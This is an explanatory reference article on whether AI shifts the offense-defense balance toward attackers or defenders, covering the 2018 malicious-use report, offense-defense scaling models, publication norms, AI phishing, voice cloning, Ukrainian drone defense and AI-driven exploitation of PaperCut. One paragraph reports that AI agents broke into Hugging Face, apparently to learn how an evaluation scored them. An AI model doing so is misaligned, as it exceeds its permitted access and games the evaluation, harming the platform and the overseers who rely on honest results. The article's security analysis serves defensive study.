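# Will AI favor attackers or defenders in the long run?

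## What did the 2018 report say about AI, attackers and defenders?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, for a given kind of conflict and given actors. The term comes from military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. Researchers now also apply it to computer security and ask how artificial intelligence (AI) will shift it. The answer is not obvious because AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them. The balance also depends on who is involved, since a large bank and a village school can fare very differently against the same fraudulent email.

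The traditional view, argued by Robert Jervis and other political scientists, is that when conquest is easy, states fear attack, so even a state with no aggressive aims has reason to arm and perhaps to strike first. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue instead that the relation between offensive advantage and welfare is U-shaped. In their model of two states, welfare is highest under strong defense but lowest when offense has an intermediate advantage, because both sides then pay for large arsenals and their wars are long. For AI-enabled threats in general, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a simpler relation, in which a shift toward offense makes harms more likely or more damaging.

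A phone's photo app might mishandle very long captions, so that a caption of the right form runs as a program. In computer security, this flaw is called a vulnerability, and a picture built to take advantage of it is an exploit. The flaw is a zero day while the attacker knows about it and the app's makers and users do not. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only the phones whose owners install it.

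*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018, is the starting point for much of the later debate about AI and the balance between attackers and defenders. It drew on a two-day workshop that Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin had chaired in Oxford a year earlier, with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from research centers at Oxford and Cambridge, the AI laboratory OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil-liberties group) and several other universities and think tanks. The report covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone uses AI, or subverts an AI system, to undermine the security of others. That limit to deliberate misuse by people excludes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face,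 a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them.

The 2018 report sorted threats into three domains, and the defender's starting position differed in each. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. In this domain, a few large companies can protect many people at once. Google's spam filter, for example, learns from the mail of all its users and benefits each of them. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones. The report predicted that attackers would gain the advantage in the near term, because the parts and software for an attack were spreading while radar, nets and interceptors stayed expensive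 and guarded mainly airports, bases and similar sites. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely. In 2018 the technology for recording and authenticating video was still ahead of the technology for forging it, but the report expressed doubt that this would last.

### From the properties of AI to three changes in threats

Brundage and colleagues base their forecasts on several properties of AI. They call a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. AI systems can exceed human ability, and they can let people act anonymously and at a psychological distance from those they hurt. New methods spread fast, and other researchers often reproduced an algorithm within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses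 that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can slip misleading examples into the data a system learns from (data poisoning), or alter an input so that the system misreads it although a person would not (an adversarial example).

According to the 2018 report, if adequate defenses are not developed, these properties would expand familiar threats, introduce new ones, and change the character of the typical attack.

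The report's main example of expansion is spear phishing. Phishing uses a message from a seemingly trustworthy sender to extract information or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, often by posing as a friend or colleague. Doing it well takes skilled labor, because someone has to choose a valuable target, study that person's contacts and write something plausible. If AI takes over part of this work, more people can attempt it, perhaps without even speaking the victim's language, and those who already do it can do far more of it. Targets who weren't worth the effort before also become worth attacking. An attack is profitable when the chance of success, multiplied by the takings, exceeds the cost of the attempt. If one message in 10,000 brings in $500, the average return is five cents per message. That wouldn't justify an hour of skilled work, but a program that writes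 messages for three cents each would make a profit.

The report also predicted that more people would be willing to attack, since a person who feels anonymous and sees no victim feels less restraint. As evidence, it cited the fact that military drone operators, who still watch their targets on a screen, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This evidence is rather indirect, because it suggests that remote killing distresses people but doesn't show how many would-be attackers such feelings now restrain.

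The 2018 report describes two sources of new threats. The first is AI's ability to do things that people cannot. Most people can't convincingly mimic a stranger's voice, but according to the report, there is no obvious reason why synthetic speech should not become indistinguishable from a real recording, which would open new ways to impersonate people. AI could also choose the path of every drone in a large swarm, which no team of human pilots could do. The second source is weaknesses in the defenders' own AI. A few altered pixels might make a self-driving car misread a stop sign that any human driver would recognize, and if thousands of cars run the same system, one trick could work on all of them at once.

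The third change is in the typical character of attacks. Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few careful ones. Generic phishing makes money despite a tiny success rate because it is cheap to send in bulk, whereas spear phishing works better but costs more. Efficient, scalable AI systems weaken this trade-off, so the average attack should become more effective, especially where AI exceeds human skill. Singling out the wealthy, or the members of one political group, has also limited how many people an attacker could reach, but it need not when software can pick the targets. Attacks should also become harder to attribute, since an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene, unlike one who uses a handgun. As AI systems with unsolved weaknesses become widespread, more attacks should exploit those weaknesses.

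### How the threat forecasts have fared

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Their examples were demonstrations by security researchers. In one, a system from the firm ZeroFox wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked a link.

Tailored phishing with AI is now well documented. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their users showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. They had the model write polite professional emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, then asked it to change the tone and use regional terms. One of the hacking groups that OpenAI linked to the accounts spent the summer of 2025 posing as senior researchers from invented institutions.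 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, the group moved from simple malicious links to long conversations that built trust before sending any harmful file.

This closely fits the forecast about language. It fits the forecast about scale less well, because the operators mainly gained speed and fluency in work they already did, and they left in giveaways such as implausible contact details. They also looked into automating mass phishing with another model, DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not confirm that they did so.

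*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on scale. The researchers started with the email addresses of 7,700 participants, searched the web for information linked to each address, and had a language model write each person a message without human help. The tailored emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. The gap was the same whether people or a language model had written the generic emails, so the gain came from the personal details and owed little to smoother prose. These results measure the softened trade-off that the 2018 report described. The gain matters because spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches, according to an industry estimate cited in the study. However, a click is only the first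 step of a break-in, so tripling the clicks does not necessarily triple the damage.

The ChatGPT case gives the least support to the forecast that attacks would be hard to attribute. In at least one instance, someone reportedly registered an account with an email address that also sent phishing messages. Attackers who use a company's AI service leave records with that company, and OpenAI shared what it found with others in the industry. Attackers who run a model on their own computers would leave no such records, so the forecast may still hold for groups that can do without commercial services.

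People now also use voice cloning to deceive others. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its embassies that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians.

The 2018 report listed model extraction as an attack on AI systems themselves. In this attack, someone reconstructs a private AI system by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. In a review of threats in late 2025, Google described frequent attempts by private companies and researchers who wanted to copy a product. These attackers look more like competitors than like the criminals and terrorists in the 2018 scenarios. Google had seen no direct attacks on the most advanced models by the skilled, persistent hacking groups that governments tend to back.

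### Which side would come out ahead

Defenders get AI too, so more threats don't necessarily mean that attackers win. In their strategic analysis, Brundage and colleagues considered what happens once both sides use AI widely, and named three things the outcome depends on.

One factor is attackers' access to AI. The 2018 report predicted that attackers' power to do harm would grow significantly within five years if researchers kept publishing as openly as they did then. It said developers and regulators would probably impose more limits as the dangers became clear, but that limits on code alone were unlikely to succeed fully, because some people would not comply and a well-funded adversary could steal code that was not public. The report gave more hope for reducing the risk from less capable attackers through more robust systems, careful disclosure and greater awareness of threats.

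Another question is whether affordable AI-enabled defenses exist. The properties of AI that make attacks cheap and numerous can do the same for defenses, as spam filters and malware detectors had already shown. But the report warned that some effective defenses, such as drones that catch other drones, could cost too much. It suggested that police might do better to detect plots early, using AI to analyze social networks or camera footage, than to put physical defenses everywhere. It added that such tools do nothing to stop abuses by an authoritarian state that owns them.

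Good defenses can exist without reaching the people who need them. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and can act first. Most potential victims are individuals, small firms, poorer states and companies slow to adopt new technology, and they depend on protection that somebody else builds into ordinary products or sells cheaply. In one of the report's invented scenarios, new AI tools for finding flaws first make big corporations and parts of Western governments safer. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same tools and release a program called WannaLaugh, which locks people's devices and demands a ransom. Fully patched systems mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household gadgets do not, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each.

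A general defense spreads more easily than one built for a single attack, so a way of authenticating any recording would be more useful than separate fixes for photographs, video and sound. Protection can also fail to spread because the people who suffer from poor security often cannot improve it. For example, when attackers take over thousands of badly secured cameras and use them to flood a website with traffic, the website's owner cannot fix the cameras. The report therefore suggested that regulation might have to change the incentives.

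The 2018 report's overall assessment was mixed. It listed several reasons for optimism: many easy improvements had not yet been made, academia rewarded solving hard security problems, consumer protection had political support in some countries, and large technology companies had reasons to cooperate on a minimum of safety for their users. It concluded that defense would probably prevail where a solution is visible, needs little new coordination and fits existing incentives.

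Many threats lack such a solution. The 2018 report predicted that securing people against manipulation would be much harder than securing machines against hacking. It noted that even cybersecurity experts fall for well-targeted phishing, and the experiment with 7,700 participants gives some support to this worry. A patch can remove a flaw from every copy of a program, but no comparable fix exists for misplaced trust. The difference is smaller where a computer system can limit the damage from a person's mistake. For example, an organization can require a second proof of identity, so that an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password needs more than the password to get in. Voters have no equivalent safeguard against a forged video, so the report's claim is strongest in politics.

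They also feared that attackers would be hard to identify and rarely punished, so that low- to medium-level attacks would become constant and erode trust. They thought governments would probably weaponize whichever kind of attack proved hardest to stop. Any balance between attackers and defenders was likely to be short-lived, because the attack surface (all the points at which a target can be attacked) is vast and the technology keeps changing. The 26 authors said they disagreed among themselves on many of these points.

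The 2018 report's summary says it analyzes, without conclusively resolving, the "long-term equilibrium" between attackers and defenders. But the strategic analysis covers only a medium term. This period starts five or more years after 2018, when both malicious uses of AI and defenses against them are common, and ends before AI removes the need for human input in attack or defense.

That endpoint matters because much of the report's reasoning concerns scarce human labor. Spear phishing was rare because it took skilled people, and defenders were short of such people too. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 82% of decision-makers at organizations in eight countries reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills. An AI that relieves the shortage helps whichever side was more held back by it. Once neither side needs people, that argument no longer applies, and the result depends on how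 much each side gains from further effort. Two of the report's 26 authors, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, addressed that question in 2019.

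## Who gains when attackers and defenders both become more capable?

If AI doubles what both attackers and defenders can do, one side may still gain an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often the case. In their models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

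### Why a fixed ratio is a poor measure

Political scientists have often expressed the offense-defense balance as a ratio. Under Sean Lynn-Jones's definition, the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to successfully attack a state that spends $1 million on defense. This implies that an attacker would need to spend $300 million against a state that spends $100 million on defense.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around half a wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as hard to overcome. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts on its eastern border, did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have defended itself notably better, even though the ratio of spending would have been the same.

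Using such a ratio also means assuming that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, and that it is certain to succeed once the attacker has spent enough. But a cyberattack on a country's power stations might disable only some of them, and chance can affect how many.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, E[S] = F(A, D). It gives the attacker's expected (average) success, E[S], when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Investment can mean money, soldiers or hours of work, and success can mean territory captured or flaws found.

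They derive two measures from this function. The ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect a given result, so a higher number means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio is the success the attacker can expect at a fixed ratio of investments, such as equal spending. Both measures can change as investment grows.

### The zero-day model

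In the software model, a program contains N flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. Defenders fix what they find. The attacker's success is the number of zero days acquired:

E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

The first part, min{N, A}, is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed the number that exist. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero days, because the model assumes that the attacker's finds are no more and no less likely than other flaws to be among the defenders' finds. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

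| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defenders miss | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching by defenders removes zero days faster than further searching by the attacker adds them.

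The ratio-for-success follows the same course. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort against defenders who invest 2, but 2 units against 5, and 5 units against 8. If the defenders invest 9, the attacker must find all ten flaws, and if they invest more, no amount of effort is enough. No single ratio can describe this contest. An attacker who always invests four times as much as the defenders can expect 7.5 zero days when the defenders invest 2.5 units, but none once they invest 10.

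If an attacker needs only one zero day to break in, the chance of having at least one matters more than the expected number, and defenders gain little security until they have found nearly every flaw. When each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws, the attacker has no zero day only if both sides found the same eight, which happens about 2% of the time. When each side finds nine, the attacker still has a 90% chance of having a zero day.

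### When OD-scaling occurs

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are sufficient for OD-scaling, though a contest can show the pattern without meeting all of them:

- **Local defense superiority:** full coverage of any one point stops the attack there. In the software model, a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender fully covers every point of attack.
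- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point.
- **Aggregative success:** the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

A ground invasion can meet the same conditions. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. At most one unit of force can usefully fight at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through after losses. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through. With five each, none do, because the defender has half a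 unit at every point and the attacker can't bring more than twice that to any of them.

This model leaves out reinforcements and differences in terrain. But a far more detailed model of ground combat by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that as both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

### Missiles and drones

Missile defense probably lacks defensive saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires its own missiles at incoming ones, and they borrow a standard formula for the expected number of hits:

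E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, which the ship divides evenly among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile which gets past the interceptors hits the ship. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.8. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce four hits on average, and 20 against 20 produce eight. The ship needs 40 interceptors to bring the average back to four, so it must quadruple its defense to offset a doubled attack.

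The same share of missiles gets through at every scale, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits. That would change if the ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors that no missile could pass, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because so many interceptors would get in one another's way.

They were less sure about drone swarms. Defensive drones could coordinate, hover in one place and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around a target. They judged it "plausible but far from certain" that swarm defense would eventually show OD-scaling. The mass attack they had in mind was speculative at the time.

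The war in Ukraine provides evidence from a related case. Russia sends large numbers of long-range attack drones, and Ukraine increasingly brings them down with small, cheap drones because other defenses are expensive. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, an attack drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, while an interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

In 2025 the balance shifted toward the attackers in Russia's drone war against Ukraine. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81% in December"* reports that Ukraine stopped 98% of long-range drones in February but as few as 80% in October. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that monitors the air war, counted 5,131 drones in December 2025, of which 987 got through. The trend then reversed, and *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's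 interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the share stopped reached 90% in March. In April, the foundation counted 722 drones that got through at an interception rate of 89%, which implies that Russia launched about 6,500. The attack had grown by more than a quarter since December, yet about a quarter fewer drones reached their targets or came down on their own.

By late February, interceptor drones were destroying about 30% of the drones that Ukraine brought down, according to the air force commander quoted by Romanenko (2026) in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. AI plays some part in this, since Kossov describes growing use of interceptors that can partly guide themselves.

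These figures do not establish OD-scaling, because the two sides did not grow at the same rate. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reported an eightfold increase in production capacity for interceptor drones in 2026, far more than the growth in Russian launches. The missile formula also predicts fewer hits when defenders add interceptors that much faster than attackers add drones. The council said over 60% of interceptor missions succeeded. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, one interceptor per attacker lets 40% through, two let 16% through and three let 6.4% through. Better results in spring 2026 could therefore come from more interceptors per attacker, without saturation. Ukraine is also defending a whole country, whose airspace is much harder to fill than the air around one ship.

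Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions widened again. Ukraine has since adapted in part. In one week of late November, it shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and neutralized 91% of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Even so, 255 jet-powered drones got past the defenses, compared with roughly 70 slower ones.

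Ballistic missiles have been much harder to stop. From September to November 2026, Ukraine intercepted only 8% of them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). This is only weak evidence for the pessimism about missile defense. When the rate fell in April, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation suggested that a shortage of American interceptors might be partly responsible, and interception rates during a shortage are a poor guide to what would happen if both sides had more weapons.

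### What happens when the assumptions change

The zero-day model assumes that each side finds flaws independently. If both sides instead found flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker would have to search harder than the defenders to find any that the defenders hadn't, no matter how much both sides invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might make the two sides' discoveries overlap more, since similar programs may notice similar mistakes. They therefore call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, even though their basic model suggests that it would help attackers first.

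Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, had argued years earlier that the overlap is small. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether defenders gain anything by finding and announcing flaws. An announcement tells every attacker about the flaw, and many people install patches slowly, so it leads to break-ins. It pays off only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw and used it in secret. Rescorla expressed this as a condition:

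r × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

Suppose the damage an attacker does before anyone else learns of a flaw is a fifth of the damage done after the flaw is announced. Announcing it then reduces the total damage only if the chance that an attacker rediscovers it is above 83%.

To estimate r, Rescorla used a public index of flaws maintained by NIST, the American standards agency. If defenders were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should have found fewer as a program aged. Rescorla saw no clear decline in four widely used operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, the rate of discovery fell significantly only for the 1999 group. The data therefore could not rule out a practically endless supply, in which case attackers would almost never rediscover a given flaw.

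The evidence is weaker than the conclusion might suggest, because Rescorla had no separate measure of how hard people were searching. Growing effort could turn up a steady number of bugs even as the supply shrank. When a participant in a 2004 mailing-list discussion objected that experts often find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a later model in which the overlap between the bugs attackers and defenders find is 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software.

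Low overlap is compatible with OD-scaling, because the model predicts low overlap when defenders have found only a small share of the flaws. With 1,000 flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect to find 9.9 zero days. With 20 units each, the attacker can expect 19.6, so doubling both efforts almost doubles the attacker's success. Rescorla's data may describe this early stage, and they cannot show whether much better tools would take defenders past it.

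The number of flaws is also fixed in the model, but updates to real programs can add new ones. If updates add five flaws a month and defenders find four, the number of undiscovered flaws grows by one a month. To reach saturation, defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, and keep doing so until they have found the existing ones too.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Lacombe and Bardin (2025) observe that as methods for finding bugs improve, they outrun the capacity to fix them, and potential vulnerabilities accumulate. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves this out. The following variation, which is this reference's own, adds it. Let p be the share of the flaws found by defenders that they actually fix in running systems. The attacker can then expect this many usable flaws:

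min{N, A} × (N − p × min{N, D}) / N

When p is 1, this is the original formula. If both sides invest equally, the number of usable flaws peaks when each invests N/(2p). If p is one half or less, they find every flaw at or before that peak, so added effort never starts to favor defenders. Even when p is higher, N(1 − p) usable flaws remain after both sides have found every flaw.

For ten flaws and p = 0.8, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks at 3.125 instead of 2.5, and the peak comes at 6.25 units of effort instead of 5. At full coverage, two usable flaws remain. The defenders already know about them, so only better repair helps. The formula treats p as constant, which overstates defenders' success if new discoveries arrive faster than people can write and install patches. The value of p also differs between organizations, so the same tools could make a well-staffed company safer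 while leaving a slower one worse off.

### Three ways technology shifts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can shift an offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did by making cyberattacks possible. It can change an existing form, so that the same investments lead to a different result. Machine guns and barbed wire did this before the First World War by making it much harder to conquer territory in Europe. Or it can increase how much each side brings to a conflict that otherwise works the same way.

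OD-scaling concerns quantity, which researchers had largely neglected. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to matter more in future because AI systems are easy to copy and scale up, as the 2018 report pointed out. In their essay *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they add that its effects should be easier to predict than those of new kinds of weapons, which call for new tactics that armies and hackers work out partly by trial and error.

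The same technology can act in more than one of these ways. An AI tool that helps attackers and defenders find more flaws increases quantity, but if it also leads both sides to the same flaws, it changes the form of the contest. In Ukraine, the growing supply of interceptor drones was mainly a change in quantity, while the switch to jet-powered drones changed the form of the conflict. A forecast made in May 2026 using only the numbers of drones and interceptors would have been out of date by July.

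## Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing an AI model gives it to both attackers and defenders, but one side may gain more from it than the other. This became a public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and held back the weights of the larger versions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce plausible fake reviews, comments and news stories. It chose a "staged release", with smaller versions first, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

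Other researchers argued that openness was safer. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, because they thought defenders should study how malicious people might use AI. They published the code for building it, gave the larger version's weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights publicly months later. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway, that knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it, and that secrecy gives little protection.

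Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, saying that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published a model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued for openness because researchers need the tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

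*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the arguments for and against publishing AI research to computer security. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker first and the public later, which is called responsible disclosure. OpenAI borrowed this term in the debate over releasing its language model GPT-2, while its critics borrowed the field's argument for prompt and full publication. But that argument depends on facts about software, such as how much it helps a programmer to know where a flaw is. GPT-2's text could deceive readers because they usually assume that a person wrote what they are reading, and a software patch can't change that habit.

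### What decides who gains

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the offense-defense balance to individual pieces of knowledge. They compare how much harm publication helps attackers do with how much it helps defenders prevent. They consider only deliberate misuse, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or the economy.

Publication matters less if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves, get it from one another, or read it in another group's paper. Researchers sometimes use the last possibility to justify publishing risky work, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude it because this reasoning would lead every group to publish. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a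 sound way to set a norm, but it doesn't reliably predict what one group's restraint will achieve, since a laboratory that withholds its work while three others publish prevents very little.

Attackers must also find the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out before they can apply it. They may need months of engineering to use a paper that gives only general results, but almost none to use finished code. Defensive research can help them too. For example, a forger can study the design of a forgery detection system to learn what to avoid.

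Publishing research most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 groups would like to misuse a new method. Fifty could invent it themselves, and another 250 could use it after reading a paper. Publishing the paper would equip those 250 groups. Adding a simple program that 600 more could run would raise the total to 850. The zone also extends to more skilled attackers when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because almost no attacker would have found it unaided.

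Like attackers, defenders may already know what a paper reveals or be unable to use it. Publication sometimes gives them a new insight and sometimes only alerts them to a problem. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology.

Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that affect how much publication helps defenders. The first is how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem. The second is whether an effective solution exists, which depends on how deeply the weakness is built into the system, whether anyone can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defense. The third is how hard it is to spread the solution. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, which is impossible with the locks or habits of millions of people.

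Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

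Master keys are a much worse case. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only simple and fully effective remedy Blaze knew of was to give up master keys. That would have been costly, and people would have had to replace the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

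Publishing research on a dangerous virus might help defenders more than attackers if scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time. It helps defenders much less if the virus is very hard to vaccinate against, as HIV has been. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* gives nuclear engineering as an even clearer example of research that does little for defenders, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

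### Are social habits harder to patch?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI can take a person's place in social interactions. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Some researchers had proposed warning the public about synthetic text, but Shevlane and Dafoe thought constant suspicion would be a burden and might lead people to distrust true information too.

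Automatic detection could help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring private phone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine calls.

Later evidence supports these doubts. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on forged video, audio and images that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Ordinary listeners aren't reliable either. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people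 recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time.

However, a defense can still work when detection fails. A company can require more than a phone call to authorize a money transfer, just as it can require a second proof of identity at login. Shevlane and Dafoe's premise is more convincing for families, who have nobody to set such rules for them.

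Political persuasion is a harder case, because there may be nothing fake to detect. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a slower and more covert method in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

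The persuasion studies measure how well the attacks work, not how much it costs to defend against them. The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring about that method, but it doesn't show that anyone could cheaply stop the stronger one. To test Shevlane and Dafoe's premise, researchers would have to try defenses, such as warning people beforehand or showing them opposing arguments, and measure how much of the effect remains and what it costs to protect a whole population.

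### Is software still the favorable case?

In Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, defenders usually gain from the disclosure of software flaws. AI now shortens the time an attacker needs to turn a disclosed flaw into an attack, so defenders may not have the weeks to respond that this argument depends on.

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage their printers. Attackers were already exploiting a serious flaw in the software when the company disclosed it on August 27, 2026, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). The company issued an emergency patch, but researchers at the security firm watchTowr found a way around it. Customers who had installed the patch immediately were therefore still exposed, and PaperCut had to issue a second one.

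Four days after the announcement, an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker began work using PaperCut's advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch. GreyNoise, which watches attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed the attack. The attacker used AI to break into a real victim's system in just under four hours. Hundreds of AI agents then compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Almost half of the systems were in education.

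The agents gained full administrative control of the wider network at only 12 organizations. GreyNoise concluded that ordinary precautions still help, and in at least one case a web firewall stopped the attack. But the attacker did not follow up on every break-in right away, so the low number is partly due to the attacker's lack of effort.

This attacker fits the Goldilocks zone, having turned other people's discovery into a campaign within a day. But PaperCut could hardly have withheld the announcement, because other attackers already knew about the flaws and customers needed to know they were in danger. The announcement helped customers who could act on it quickly, and it also helped an attacker who could act faster than the rest.

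The PHP case of October 2026 went better for defenders. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In August 2026, an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). The researchers told PHP's maintainers privately, and the plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21.

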